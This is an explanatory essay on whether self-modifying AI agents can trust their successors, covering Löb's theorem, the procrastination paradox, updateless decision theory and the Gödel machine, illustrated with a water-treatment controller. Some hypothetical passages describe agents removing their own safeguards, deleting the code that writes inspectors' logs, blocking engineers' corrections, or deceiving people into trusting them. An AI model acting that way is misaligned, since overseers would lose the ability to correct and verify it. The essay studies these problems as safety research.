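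Call a program good if every program in every such chain that starts with it takes the chocolate. Payor's first candidate takes the chocolate and accepts $Y$ whenever $T$ proves that $Y$ is good. If $T$ proves only truths, this program is good. But to accept a copy of itself, it would need a proof that all the successors it accepts are good, which means a proof of

$$\Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y) \rightarrow \mathrm{good}(Y) \quad\text{for every } Y.$$

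Let $Y$ be a program that refuses chocolate. Because $Y$ is provably not good, this instance of the statement amounts to the consistency of $T$, and the program therefore rejects itself.

Payor then changes the definition. A program $X$ is good in the new sense if

$$X \text{ takes the chocolate, and for every } Y \text{ that } X \text{ accepts, } \Box\,\mathrm{good}_{\text{new}}(Y).$$

The new program accepts $Y$ exactly when $T$ proves that $Y$ is good in the new sense. To accept a copy of itself, it needs a proof that every successor it accepts is provably good in the new sense. This is already its rule for accepting successors, so it only has to prove the trivial statement $\Box\,\mathrm{good}_{\text{new}}(Y) \rightarrow \Box\,\mathrm{good}_{\text{new}}(Y)$. The program has to prove that a proof of its successors' safety will exist when it accepts them, but not that they will be safe.

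The new program also accepts every successor that the old one accepted. Anyone who trusts $T$ can conclude that a program that is good in the new sense is also good in the old sense, by following the chain of proofs and accepting each proved statement as true. As with Fallenstein's $\kappa$, only an outsider can draw this reassuring conclusion. A commenter worried that the circular definition might have many solutions, and that agents with different solutions would distrust each other. The commenter withdrew the objection because, by Löb's theorem, all the solutions are provably equivalent.

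Payor says that the idea is at least 13 years old and calls the result brittle. It depends on the definition of goodness having one layer of provability exactly where the program has one. For example, the new program rejects a bot that accepts $Y$ when $T$ proves that a proof of $Y$'s goodness exists. To approve this bot, the program would have to prove $\Box\Box\,\mathrm{good}_{\text{new}}(Y) \rightarrow \Box\,\mathrm{good}_{\text{new}}(Y)$. For a $Y$ that refuses chocolate, $T$ would then prove its own inconsistency, by Löb's theorem. Yet if $T$ proves only truths, this bot is as safe as the program that rejects it. Payor suspects that allowing more layers would cause other difficulties.

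Cousin_it had proposed a different rule for the same problem. Losing in one step means refusing chocolate, losing in two steps means accepting a program that refuses it, and so on. Program $X$ accepts $Y$ if Peano arithmetic proves that, for every $n$, if $X$ can't lose in $n$ steps then neither can $Y$. $X$ accepts itself, since the statement is then trivial. $X$ is also safe if Peano arithmetic proves only truths. $X$ can't lose in one step because it takes the chocolate. No successor it accepts can then lose in one step, so $X$ can't lose in two steps, and so on. The rule requires only that a successor be no worse than the program it replaces. An earlier attempt at the same trick accepted every losing program, so small differences between such rules can matter a great deal.

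### Whether safe self-modification needs the property

The original formal property is that an agent can prove, in its own theory, that a successor with the same theory and the same rule will achieve the goal. This property is not necessary for safety. Payor's first program lacks it and is safe if $T$ proves only truths, and so are programs that accept only exact copies of themselves or no successors at all. Such programs lose the ability to improve. The obstacle therefore shows that an agent with this rule will turn down successors that are in fact fine, but not that a self-modifying agent must go wrong.

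Many successors don't raise the problem. In the register example, $M_1$ could build an $M_2$ that calculates each pair's sum and product and writes the pair only if both are correct. $T$ can prove that this program never writes a wrong pair, without assuming its own soundness, because the program's safety rests on a calculation. Likewise, a chlorine controller whose final step reduces any larger order to 4 milligrams per litre provably respects the cap, whatever its other parts do. If its successors cannot rewrite that step, they all respect the cap too. The obstacle arises when a proof is the only ground for trusting an action, as when the agent has to judge whether a new treatment method will corrode the pipes over twenty years and there is no easy final check.

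Probabilistic reasoning may be another solution. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

The best case for wanting the property concerns agents that are free to revise their own rules. Engineers can build in the assumption that $T$ is trustworthy, and Payor's program needs nothing more. An agent that examines this assumption and can't justify it might keep the rule anyway or replace it with something that carries no guarantee. Löb's theorem doesn't settle which of these a capable system would do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say in a footnote that they don't expect the difficulty to block the development of AI. If they are right, developers will build self-modifying systems whether or not anyone finds a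 satisfactory way around the obstacle, and those systems will accept their successors on some ground other than this kind of proof.

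## Proofs that hold while the goal is never reached

Even if some way around the Löbian obstacle lets an agent approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, this approval doesn't guarantee that any agent in a sequence of successors will achieve the goal. In the procrastination paradox, every agent in an endless sequence proves that some agent will do a job, but none of them does it.

### The button

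*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose goal is met if it ever presses a certain button. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same source code, so doing nothing amounts to building an identical successor. The agent presses the button unless it finds a proof that waiting is just as good.

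Let $P_t$ mean that the agent presses the button at step $t$, and let $G_t$ mean that it presses at step $t$ or later. The agent waits at step $t$ only if it has found a proof of $G_{t+1}$ in its theory $T$. Now suppose that $T$ trusts itself, so that it proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every $\varphi$. Then $T$ can prove $G_{t+1}$:

1. The source code shows that at step $t+1$ the agent will either press the button or have a proof that it will press later. In symbols, $P_{t+1} \lor \Box G_{t+2}$.
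2. Since $T$ trusts its own proofs, $\Box G_{t+2} \rightarrow G_{t+2}$.
3. Therefore $P_{t+1} \lor G_{t+2}$, which is the same as $G_{t+1}$.

The agent finds this short proof at step $t$ and waits. The same argument works for every $t$, so the agent follows its rule by waiting at every step and never presses the button.

### Where the argument goes wrong

The fault is in line 2, because by Löb's theorem a theory that proves its own soundness schema proves everything. As Fallenstein and Soares note, $T$ would even prove that the agent's fallback is the worst possible policy, which here means that nothing is worse than pressing the button.

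The paradox also arises in consistent theories. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's infinite sequence consists of theories that each prove the next one sound. Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but unsound. If the agent uses $T_t$ at step $t$, line 2 becomes "if $T_{t+1}$ proves $G_{t+2}$, then $G_{t+2}$", which $T_t$ proves, so the agent again waits forever.

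A consistent theory can be wrong in this way. $T_t$ proves that the agent will press the button at some later step. For any particular later step, such as step 1000, it can also simulate the agent and prove that the agent waits. No contradiction follows, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of these facts about individual steps.

Such a theory has only nonstandard models, which satisfy the axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). In such a model, the agent presses the button at a time that comes after every real time step. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a general theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models.

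Replacing soundness with a weaker requirement helps only if the new requirement is weak enough. Even 2-consistency, which is weaker than soundness but stronger than consistency, is too strong. It is known that no computer program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) investigates whether such sequences can exist if they are too complicated for a program to list. Even if some do, it is hard to see how an agent would use one, since it has to work out which theory to give its successor.

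A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* explains the failure less technically. The agents have an inductive step, that waiting is fine if a later agent will press the button, but no base case. A last agent would provide one, because it would have no successor to rely on and would press the button itself. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* makes the same point with a parable about a theorem that infinitely many mathematicians claim to have proved. Each one's proof relies on their thesis advisor having proved it, so nobody ever did the mathematics.

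### Certainty instead of proof

Agents that reason with probabilities don't face the obstacle to self-trust in the same form, but the main post on reflective oracles shows how they can still run into the paradox. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

Let $b_i$ be the probability the oracle assigns to agent $i$ or a later agent pressing the button. Agent $i$ must press if $b_{i+1} < 1$ and may do either if $b_{i+1} = 1$. Suppose that $b_i < 1$ for some agent. Then $b_{i+1} < 1$ too, because any press counted in $b_{i+1}$ is also counted in $b_i$. But then agent $i$ must press, which makes $b_i = 1$, a contradiction. So every $b_i$ equals 1, and no agent has to press. The oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to somebody pressing the button while every agent leaves it alone.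 This result is slightly weaker than the one for the self-trusting theory, since these agents are allowed to wait forever but not forced to.

Paul Christiano and colleagues developed another probabilistic system to try to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but according to Fallenstein and Soares, it has the paradox in almost the same form. The problem therefore seems unlikely to be specific to formal proofs.

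### What the repairs give up

If the agent reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it presses the button straight away. It can't infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable, so it can't justify waiting and uses its fallback. Fallenstein and Soares describe this limitation, the Löbian obstacle, as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. But the limitation also prevents the agent from justifying obviously safe rewrites of itself. Any repair that allows those rewrites must still prevent endless waiting.

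If the agent uses a tower of ever weaker theories, each wait uses up a level, so the agent presses the button when it reaches $T_0$. Useful rewrites also use up levels, so their number is still limited.

Fallenstein's unspecified number $\kappa$ supplies a base case in another way. The agent's goal is to press the button within $\kappa$ steps from now. Because $\kappa$ might be 0, which would require pressing immediately, the agent can't prove that waiting is acceptable. It therefore presses the button, but it would also reject a harmless one-step wait.

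Fallenstein's 2013 note gives an endless sequence of theories that prove only truths. Each theory proves that the next is consistent, but not that it is sound, which is enough for a limited kind of trust. Suppose $T_{n+1}$ proves that a chlorine controller never orders more than 4 milligrams per litre. If the controller in fact ordered 5 at step 500, $T_{n+1}$ could also prove that by calculating the program's first 500 steps, and so would contradict itself. Since $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent, $T_n$ can prove that the controller never exceeds the cap.

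An agent that uses this sequence can approve rewrites indefinitely based on claims that something bad never happens, but not on claims that something good will eventually happen. If "the agent will press the button at some time" is false, no finite calculation can reveal the error, so a consistent system can still prove the false claim.

Fallenstein and Soares get part of the way back by discounting the future. Let $U_t(a)$, between 0 and 1, be the expected utility that action $a$ brings at step $t$, and let $\gamma_t$ be the weight of that step, where the weights have a finite sum. The agent prefers $a$ to its fallback $f$ only after proving that $a$ has at least as high a weighted total. This is equivalent to the following inequality for all whole numbers $m$ and $n$:

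$$\sum_{t=0}^{m} \gamma_t U_t(a) + \sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty} \gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma_t U_t(f).$$

The left side assigns $a$ the maximum utility at every step after $m$, and the right side assigns $f$ zero utility at every step after $n$. Both assumptions favor $a$, so if $a$ is at least as good as $f$, the inequality holds for all $m$ and $n$. If $a$ is worse, this advantage shrinks as $m$ and $n$ grow, until the inequality fails. Each instance is a finite calculation, provided the utilities, the weights and their total are computable rational numbers. The whole comparison is therefore a "for all" claim, which the agents in the sound sequence can trust.

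If pressing the button at step $t$ is worth $2^{-t}$, then pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most a half, so the agent presses now. The drawback of this discounting is that events far enough in the future hardly matter. A participant in the discussion of reflective oracles asks whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died would be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely, provided it lasted long enough. Anyone who answers no has a goal that discounting can't express. Fallenstein and Soares present these repairs as partial and the general problem as open.

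Another participant finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because infinite situations seem very unlikely and many ways of reasoning break down in them. A line of agents with a known end would press the button eventually, but a real system can have a finite life and still use a model in which there is always a next step. A waterworks controller that must flush the filters "at some time" and assumes there will always be another week could put it off until the plant closes. If it knew the closing date, it might flush them in the final week, which would meet the formal goal but bring the town little benefit.

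### Successors that do nothing

The waiting agents fail because they prove something false, at least in the proof-based versions. A sequence of agents can fail even when everything they prove is true.

A designer might find a proof that a successor will achieve $G$ too demanding a requirement, since the successor might look for a way to achieve $G$ and not find one. Weaver suggests redefining the goal so that, for example, an exhaustive search that finds no method counts as an acceptable outcome. A more cautious-sounding relaxation is to accept a successor if $T$ proves that the successor and its own successors will either achieve $G$ or disturb nothing. The agent then has to prove $G \lor N$, where $N$ means "nothing is disturbed".

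Suppose a program ignores its sensors, affects nothing outside itself and starts a copy of itself at each step, which doesn't count as a disturbance. The first copy disturbs nothing, and if one copy disturbs nothing, neither does the next, because it is the same program. By induction, $T$ proves $N$, and so it proves $G \lor N$. Each program in the endless sequence is therefore allowed to start the next, even though the goal $G$ is never reached.

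The proof depends only on the program's code, not on trust in anyone's proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't block it. No theory has to become weaker, and repairing the logic wouldn't help. At the waterworks, the rule would be "either disinfect the water or leave the pump alone". Generations of controllers could follow this rule by leaving the pump alone while the town drank untreated river water.

The idle program and a program that disinfects the water are equally acceptable under the rule, but a search is likely to find the idle one because it is short and its proof is easy. The other program needs a proof about pumps and chlorine.

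Fallenstein and Soares deliberately accept something similar. In their design, an intelligent but not fully trusted component, the suggester, proposes actions, and the agent takes an action only if it has a proof that the action is at least as good as a fallback. They propose "do nothing" as a possible fallback because it is unlikely to destroy the world. An agent that always does nothing therefore meets the proof requirement. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel had described the aim as an AI that is probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. Fallenstein and Soares rely on the proof requirement to prevent destruction and on the suggester to provide benefits. This division of labour is sensible, but the proofs give no reason to expect $G$.

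Requiring successors to do strictly better than nothing would exclude a line of successors that stays idle, but it again requires a proof that something will succeed. Another problem arises if successors must instead do strictly better than the current program would if it kept running. This is the case in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it proves that doing so is better. The machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent, so it can't rule out that its current program will later accept an optimal policy through a faulty proof. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove any rewrite strictly better than staying as it is.

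### Any goal at all

When an agent approves a successor, its reasoning depends on both agents pursuing $G$, but not on what $G$ is. If $G$ is "the tap water is poisonous", an agent that trusts its successor's proofs can approve a successor that will poison the water, using the same steps a benign agent could use to approve a benign successor. Similarly, the agent in Fallenstein and Soares's model has a definition of expected utility but never evaluates whether that definition is good.

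Few engineers would write down a goal like that, but they might well choose a poor one. If $G$ is just the chlorine cap, a controller that disinfects the water can approve a successor that never orders any chlorine. That single replacement preserves the goal but ends the disinfection that made the first controller worth having. Tiling does not protect good behaviour that the designers left out of $G$.

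Preserving the original condition faithfully also makes mistakes harder to correct. The engineers might notice the problem and design a better controller that keeps the tap water safe but occasionally exceeds the cap. The old controller would reject it, and unless the engineers can bypass the agent's rule, they have to keep the condition they first wrote.

The natural defence is that nobody offered goal preservation as the whole of safety. *New report*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares, describes the challenge of ensuring that the result of repeated self-improvement serves human interests, and calls reliable reasoning about future versions "one aspect of this challenge". The paper was the fourth of six on the institute's research agenda. On this view, choosing a good $G$ is a separate task, and even a perfect choice would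 be no use if the agent couldn't preserve its goal.

This is a fair answer to the objection that tiling alone doesn't make a system safe. But it doesn't address the button example, where $G$ is exactly what the designers wanted and the agents approve their successors, yet $G$ is never achieved. The value of preserving a goal also still depends on the other requirements. Reliably preserving a bad goal can be worse than not preserving it, because it removes chances to recover. So before the first rewrite, designers need either a good $G$ or a way to change it later.

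They could try to cover the second of these by adding to $G$ a condition that the agent accepts corrections from its operators. Tiling would then preserve that condition as faithfully as everything else in $G$. But somebody would first have to define "accepts corrections", and the definition could be as flawed as the chlorine cap.

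## Replacing proof with expected utility

An agent that acts only on proofs tends either to reject harmless successors or to trust its theory in ways that can mean the goal is never reached. In response, some researchers study agents that maximise expected utility instead. Such an agent scores each possible outcome, weights each score by how likely it thinks the outcome is, and picks the action with the highest total. It can leave its successor alone if it expects that to be at least as good as changing it, even without a proof that the successor will achieve $G$.

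### Why probabilities help

Löb's theorem relies on positive introspection, the step from $\Box A$ to $\Box\Box A$. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that reasoners who use probabilities have only a weaker version of this step. In the systems he considered, a reasoner that gives a statement a probability of 90% can't be sure that the probability is at least 90%, but it can be almost sure that the probability is at least 89.9%, or any other figure below 90%. This gap blocks the usual proof of Löb's theorem, whose last step needs the two figures to match.

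Armstrong also gave a counterexample to applying Löb's theorem to the reasoner. Let $F$ be a contradiction. The reasoner can show that it gives $F$ a probability below 1%, so it can show "if I give $F$ at least 90%, then $F$", because the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem applied, the reasoner would have to accept $F$, which it rejects. The reasoner can therefore know that it doesn't believe contradictions, whereas a consistent theory of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

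Escaping the theorem doesn't yet give an agent a reason to trust its successor, and Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong proved no positive result about tiling. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed in 2016, comes closer. It is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them, and improves those probabilities as it computes. In the long run, it defers to its later probabilities. Roughly, conditional on later giving a claim more than 70%, it gives the claim at least about 70% now. This property resembles the soundness schema but causes no contradiction. However, it holds only in the limit, and it concerns beliefs rather than choices, so an agent could trust everything its successor will believe and still dislike what the successor will do.

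*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018) tried to extend the analysis from beliefs to choices, for an agent that picks both an action and the next program to run at every step. The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent can work out what move a rival program would make. Without this assumption, an agent that half remembers a hamster dance, in an environment that rewards the dance, would do better by handing control to a program that knows the steps. If the agent can compute that program's next move, it can copy the move instead. The argument also assumes that the agent, on a given supposition, trusts the estimates its later self will make on that supposition. A commenter thought this unreasonable, and the author became less confident of it during the discussion. The author had already called the proof "ultimately unsatisfactory" because it needs exact equalities,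 while logical induction supplies approximate ones.

### Demski's change of approach

Abram Demski gave his reasons for abandoning the proof-based approach in the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for people to work on tiling with him in early 2025. He thought that probabilistic results could be strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions", and that expected value describes agents better anyway. He also objected to the idea of proving every action safe. He would rather prove safety properties of the system overall, show that they tile under assumptions as reasonable as possible, and then check what happens when the assumptions are not quite true. (He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.)

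The last part of that plan is the most relevant to practical safety. When a proof has a slightly false premise, an engineer cannot tell from the proof whether the conclusion is slightly or disastrously false. With expected utilities, researchers can at least ask how much harm a small error would do.

A reader asked whether developers could avoid some of the difficulty by keeping part of the learning algorithm fixed while the rest of the system becomes very powerful. Demski doubted it, because people who don't know what algorithm a system has learned can't rule out that it contains inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. He added that knowing what the system converges to isn't enough, because interesting learning systems take too long to converge. His answer also counts against relying on results that hold only in the limit, including those for logical induction.

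### Trust as a preference

Demski and colleagues define trust between agent-moments, where an agent-moment is an agent at the time of a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. Trust is relative to a set of possible modifications. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones with respect to modifications that could violate those properties.

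The paper considers four applications of tiling theorems. An AI system that trusts its later self has no motive to remove its own safeguards. Between agents in general, trust serves as a test of rationality, because a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent. When people decide whether to trust an AI system, the question is whether they would have cause to wish it had been different. An AI system that trusts people would let them make their own decisions, including the decision to change it, which is part of what researchers call corrigibility. The paper says that tiling theorems are still far from giving significant practical advice on any of these.

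*Seeking Collaborators* makes a good argument for wanting the first kind of trust even in a system that isn't supposed to modify itself. If an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its developers are effectively working against it and have to keep denying it that chance.

### Updateless decision theory

Agents that follow the most popular decision theories don't always trust themselves in this sense. In the puzzle of counterfactual mugging, Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks for \$10. If it lands tails, Omega pays \$100, but only to someone who would have handed over the \$10 on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth

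$$\tfrac12 \times 100 - \tfrac12 \times 10 = 45 \text{ dollars}.$$

After the coin lands heads, paying is a pure loss. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause, and evidential decision theory ranks them by what they are evidence for. Both recommend refusing. An agent that follows either theory would do well to rewrite itself before the toss so that it pays if the coin lands heads. Otherwise, the later agent will make a choice that the earlier one would want to prevent, even though it isn't wrong about any fact.

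In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), which picks the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. The agent evaluates actions using its prior $p$, the probabilities it held before making any observations. In the first version, UDT 1.0, an agent that observes $o$ picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$E_p[\,u \mid \text{I do } a \text{ on observing } o\,],$$

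where $u$ is its utility. It pays Omega, because under the prior the rule "pay on heads" is worth \$45.

UDT 1.0 still fails to coordinate with itself. Suppose somebody asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it gets \$10 if it presses green both times, \$5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

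Suppose the agent's prior gives an 80% chance that its other choice is red, whichever button it presses now. Red is then worth $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ dollars and green $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ dollars, so it presses red. If it reasons the same way the other time, it gets \$5, although pressing green twice would have paid \$10. It presses red whenever it thinks the probability that its other choice is red is above two thirds. More accurate beliefs wouldn't help, because an agent that correctly predicted its other choice to be red would have even more reason to press red.

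Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation. Pressing green twice earns \$10, pressing red twice earns \$5, and the mixed policies earn nothing, so UDT 1.1 presses green.

The example also shows how self-trust can fail. Suppose the UDT 1.0 agent has a third option the first time, which is to press green and rewrite its program to press green again. The agent chooses this option because it is worth \$10, while pressing red is worth \$4.

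### The simplest theorems

Any tiling theorem must assume some kind of fairness, since an environment could otherwise punish agents for leaving themselves unchanged. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish agents for walking east, because they can walk in another direction, but unfair to punish a program for being written in C++ rather than Python. Their Policy Fairness assumption is that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour.

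The theorem for UDT 1.1 follows almost immediately. Every self-modifying action has an imitation that looks the same from outside but leaves the program unchanged. A robot, for example, can pretend to solder its own circuits. So for any policy that includes self-modification, there is another policy that performs the imitation instead and afterwards does whatever the modified program would have done. The two policies are equally good by Policy Fairness, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy.

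The paper calls this result "not very satisfying". A single computation chooses every action, so no decision-maker has to trust another whose choices it can't predict. The theorem therefore doesn't address the Vingean principle. It also isn't feasible to build powerful agents that settle all their future choices in advance.

UDT 1.0 makes each choice separately, so it is a better test. The first theorem about it adds an assumption called Policy Coordination: if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of its actions, judged alone, is at least as good as the agent's actual action. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action at some observation. Policy Fairness implies that the imitating policy is just as good overall, so Policy Coordination implies that its action at that observation is at least as good as the self-modifying one. This contradicts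 the strict preference.

The button example violates Policy Coordination. Pressing green twice is better overall than pressing red twice, but green alone is worth \$2 and red alone \$4. The assumption therefore excludes the cases in which UDT 1.0 has a reason to modify itself. The paper openly acknowledges that the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

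### A theorem about unpredicted choices

Their main theorem replaces Policy Coordination with assumptions about how the agent reasons. The agent doesn't know what it will do later, but it knows that UDT 1.0 will determine the choice. The theorem covers only self-modifications that fix a single action at one other observation, and that action can't itself be a modification.

Let $m$ be such an action, which forces the action $b$ later, and let $\hat m$ be its harmless imitation. Write $V(a,b)$ for the expected utility of doing $a$ now and $b$ later, and $V(a)$ for the expected utility of doing $a$ now and leaving the later choice open. Among all pairs of an ordinary action now and any action later, one has the highest value. The proof follows.

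1. By a finer version of fairness, $V(m) = V(\hat m, b)$. Forcing $b$ is worth the same as pretending to force it and then doing $b$ anyway.
2. $V(\hat m, b)$ is at most the value of the best pair.
3. The value of the best pair is at most what the agent expects if it takes the best action now and the later choice is "whichever action belongs to the best pair". The authors call this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax.
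4. The action that belongs to the best pair is also the one UDT 1.0 will pick by itself. This is Action Coordination.
5. The agent is certain that its later choice follows UDT 1.0, so it can drop that condition. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action now, $\max_a V(a)$.

Therefore $V(m) \le \max_a V(a)$, and the agent doesn't strictly prefer $m$. In the button example, the proof fails at step 4, because the best pair contains green and UDT 1.0 probably picks red. An appendix has a variant of the theorem that assumes the agent is certain that learning one of its choices wouldn't change the best action for the other. The button example violates this assumption too, since an agent that knows it pressed green the first time should press green again.

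In this proof, one decision-maker does trust another because of how it chooses. But most of the trust comes from step 3, where the agent has to expect at least the full value of its later choice before it knows what the choice will be. The paper compares this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it, and concedes that it is almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

Suppose a chess program's finished search would give its best reply a 90% chance of winning. Before the search, when the only information is that the program will play the best reply, a sensible estimate of its chances might be 70%. The program could then choose a rewrite that forces a decent reply already rated at 80%. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the estimate before the search to be at least 90%.

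*Probabilistic Tiling* gives a more extreme case, in which a causal agent plays a guessing game against a perfect predictor and always loses. After a while, the agent may value "heads" and "tails" at 0.5 each but "whatever I pick" at 0, so it justifiably has no trust in its own choices.

So the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion, but it is still useful. To find out whether a proposed agent would trust itself, we can now check separately whether it coordinates with itself and whether it values its later choices highly enough. The paper presents all these results as mathematical sketches. It also suggests that the severe limits on self-modification can be relaxed, but not entirely, because an agent that learns from experience can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

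### The agent's own standards

In all these theorems, $p$ and $u$ are the agent's own beliefs and preferences, and both may be bad. As in the proof-based approach, an agent can preserve a bad goal as reliably as a good one. It can also preserve a bad belief. Suppose a chlorine controller is certain that its pump delivers exactly what it orders, while the real pump delivers three times as much. The controller trusts a successor with the same belief, and it sees no benefit in making the successor check a flow meter, even though the check would reveal the error.

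Observations may not correct such a mistake, because an updateless agent keeps judging policies by its prior. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased, all biases are equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. After 20 heads in 20 practice tosses, the chance of another head is $21/22$, or about 95%. If Omega decides whether to pay based only on what the agent would do after seeing these 20 heads, the agent should refuse to pay, because paying is worthwhile only when the chance of heads is below $10/11$, or about 91%. If Omega instead considers what the agent would do after every possible run of practice tosses, a UDT agent ignores the evidence and pays.

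Both answers are correct for an agent with a good prior. But the agent follows evidence only when its prior implies that doing so is worthwhile, so the quality of the prior matters a lot. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and the authors call such a prior "terrible". They want an agent that uses later information whenever this is advantageous, but they aren't yet sure how to get one. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski calls the need to supply a prior "a real cost of UDT". He adds that agents can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances, and that many learning methods, including Bayesian updating, don't guarantee that an agent's probabilities will eventually match the facts.

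The theorems are also limited because they show only that an agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. It may still be indifferent. If the controller's utility depends on the water but not on the log that inspectors read, deleting the code that writes the log doesn't lower that utility, and the theorems don't guarantee that the controller will leave the code alone.

The formal definition of trust is furthest from the practical concern when a person is the one trusting. If an AI system deceives someone into liking it, that person trusts the system by the formal definition, because they don't prefer to modify it. But the original question was whether people would have *cause* to wish the system were different, and the deceived person plainly does. The theorems don't cover this case anyway, because they assume that earlier and later choices maximise the same utility under the same prior,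 and people don't share a utility function or a prior with an AI system. Demski acknowledges a related limit in *Seeking Collaborators*, which is that researchers could completely solve tiling for agents with limited computing power and still learn little about when people should trust AI.

Self-trust isn't necessary for safety either. The agent that rewrites itself to press green twice doesn't trust its later self, but the rewrite is an improvement. An AI system might likewise make its successor better informed or more careful. If researchers find that a design doesn't tile, they still have to work out what it would change itself into.

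### Weakening the assumptions

Demski reports in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) that a follow-up paper no longer treats self-modifying actions as a separate class with certain effects. Instead, it assumes that every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He considers this an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) is more ambitious, though its results should count as provisional. It allows the agent to undervalue its later best choice by up to $\varepsilon$. The chain of inequalities then shows that self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most $\varepsilon$. This error doesn't compound, because the proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once. Errors in the other steps add to it. Demski wanted this kind of check, which shows how much a slightly false assumption affects the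 result.

The agent then repeatedly faces the same decision problem and learns from the rewards. Under further assumptions, its average preference for self-modification over $T$ rounds tends to zero as $T$ grows. This still allows rare large errors. Suppose the agent strongly prefers to modify itself in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. That is 100 of the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 of the first million, so the average tends to zero even though the strong preference keeps recurring. This may be good enough for reversible changes, but one such round is enough for the agent to modify itself permanently.

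The further assumptions matter too. One version requires that what the agent does at one decision carries no information about what it does at the other, and that a single action is best whatever happens at the other decision. The button example fails the second condition, because the best button to press depends on the other choice. Another version drops both conditions but has the agent keep trying every combination of ordinary choices, ever more rarely but without end. In repeated play, such an agent would discover that green twice pays \$10. (In the 2018 argument, by contrast, such exploration broke the proof.)

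The agent never has to try an irreversible self-modification, because imitating one gives it the same information. But some ordinary actions are also dangerous. A chlorine controller that tried every combination would sometimes send out untreated water. An agent that faces a decision only once can't use this method.

Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and wants to model something closer to what happens in leading AI companies, according to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The agents in his newer model do update on what they learn. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents AI progress, and he asks when one should trust the other. Unlike the agents in the 2025 theorems, these two need not start from the same beliefs.

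## Automated checks on self-modifying programs

An agent can trust its later self on bad grounds, so engineers have reason to want a separate check on each change. A gate is an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change to a program, such as a proof checker, a set of tests, or a second AI model that reviews code. Every gate has to decide in finite time, but whether a change is an improvement can depend on everything the new program will ever do.

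### The Gödel machine

The strictest gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof of its benefit. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-rewriting program around this rule. One part of the program deals with the environment while another part searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function $u$, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher produces replacement programs and attempted proofs until it proves that

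$$u(\text{switch to the replacement now}) > u(\text{keep the current program}).$$

The machine then runs the replacement, which can overwrite any of the old software, including the proof searcher.

The current program would go on searching, so the value of keeping it already includes any better replacement it might find later. A switch that passes the gate therefore beats waiting for another one, and in this sense Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal. He expects some of the proofs to be easy. To show that it pays to double the speed of a subroutine, for example, the machine doesn't have to calculate its total future reward. (Fallenstein and Soares's argument that the machine can't prove any rewrite strictly better than staying as it is would rule out even this proof.)

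The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements. Suppose a chlorine controller's axioms wrongly state that the river carries no germs in winter. The controller could then validly prove that deleting its winter disinfection routine saves money at no risk. A bad utility function is also hard to remove, because the machine can replace it only if the old function rates the replacement more highly.

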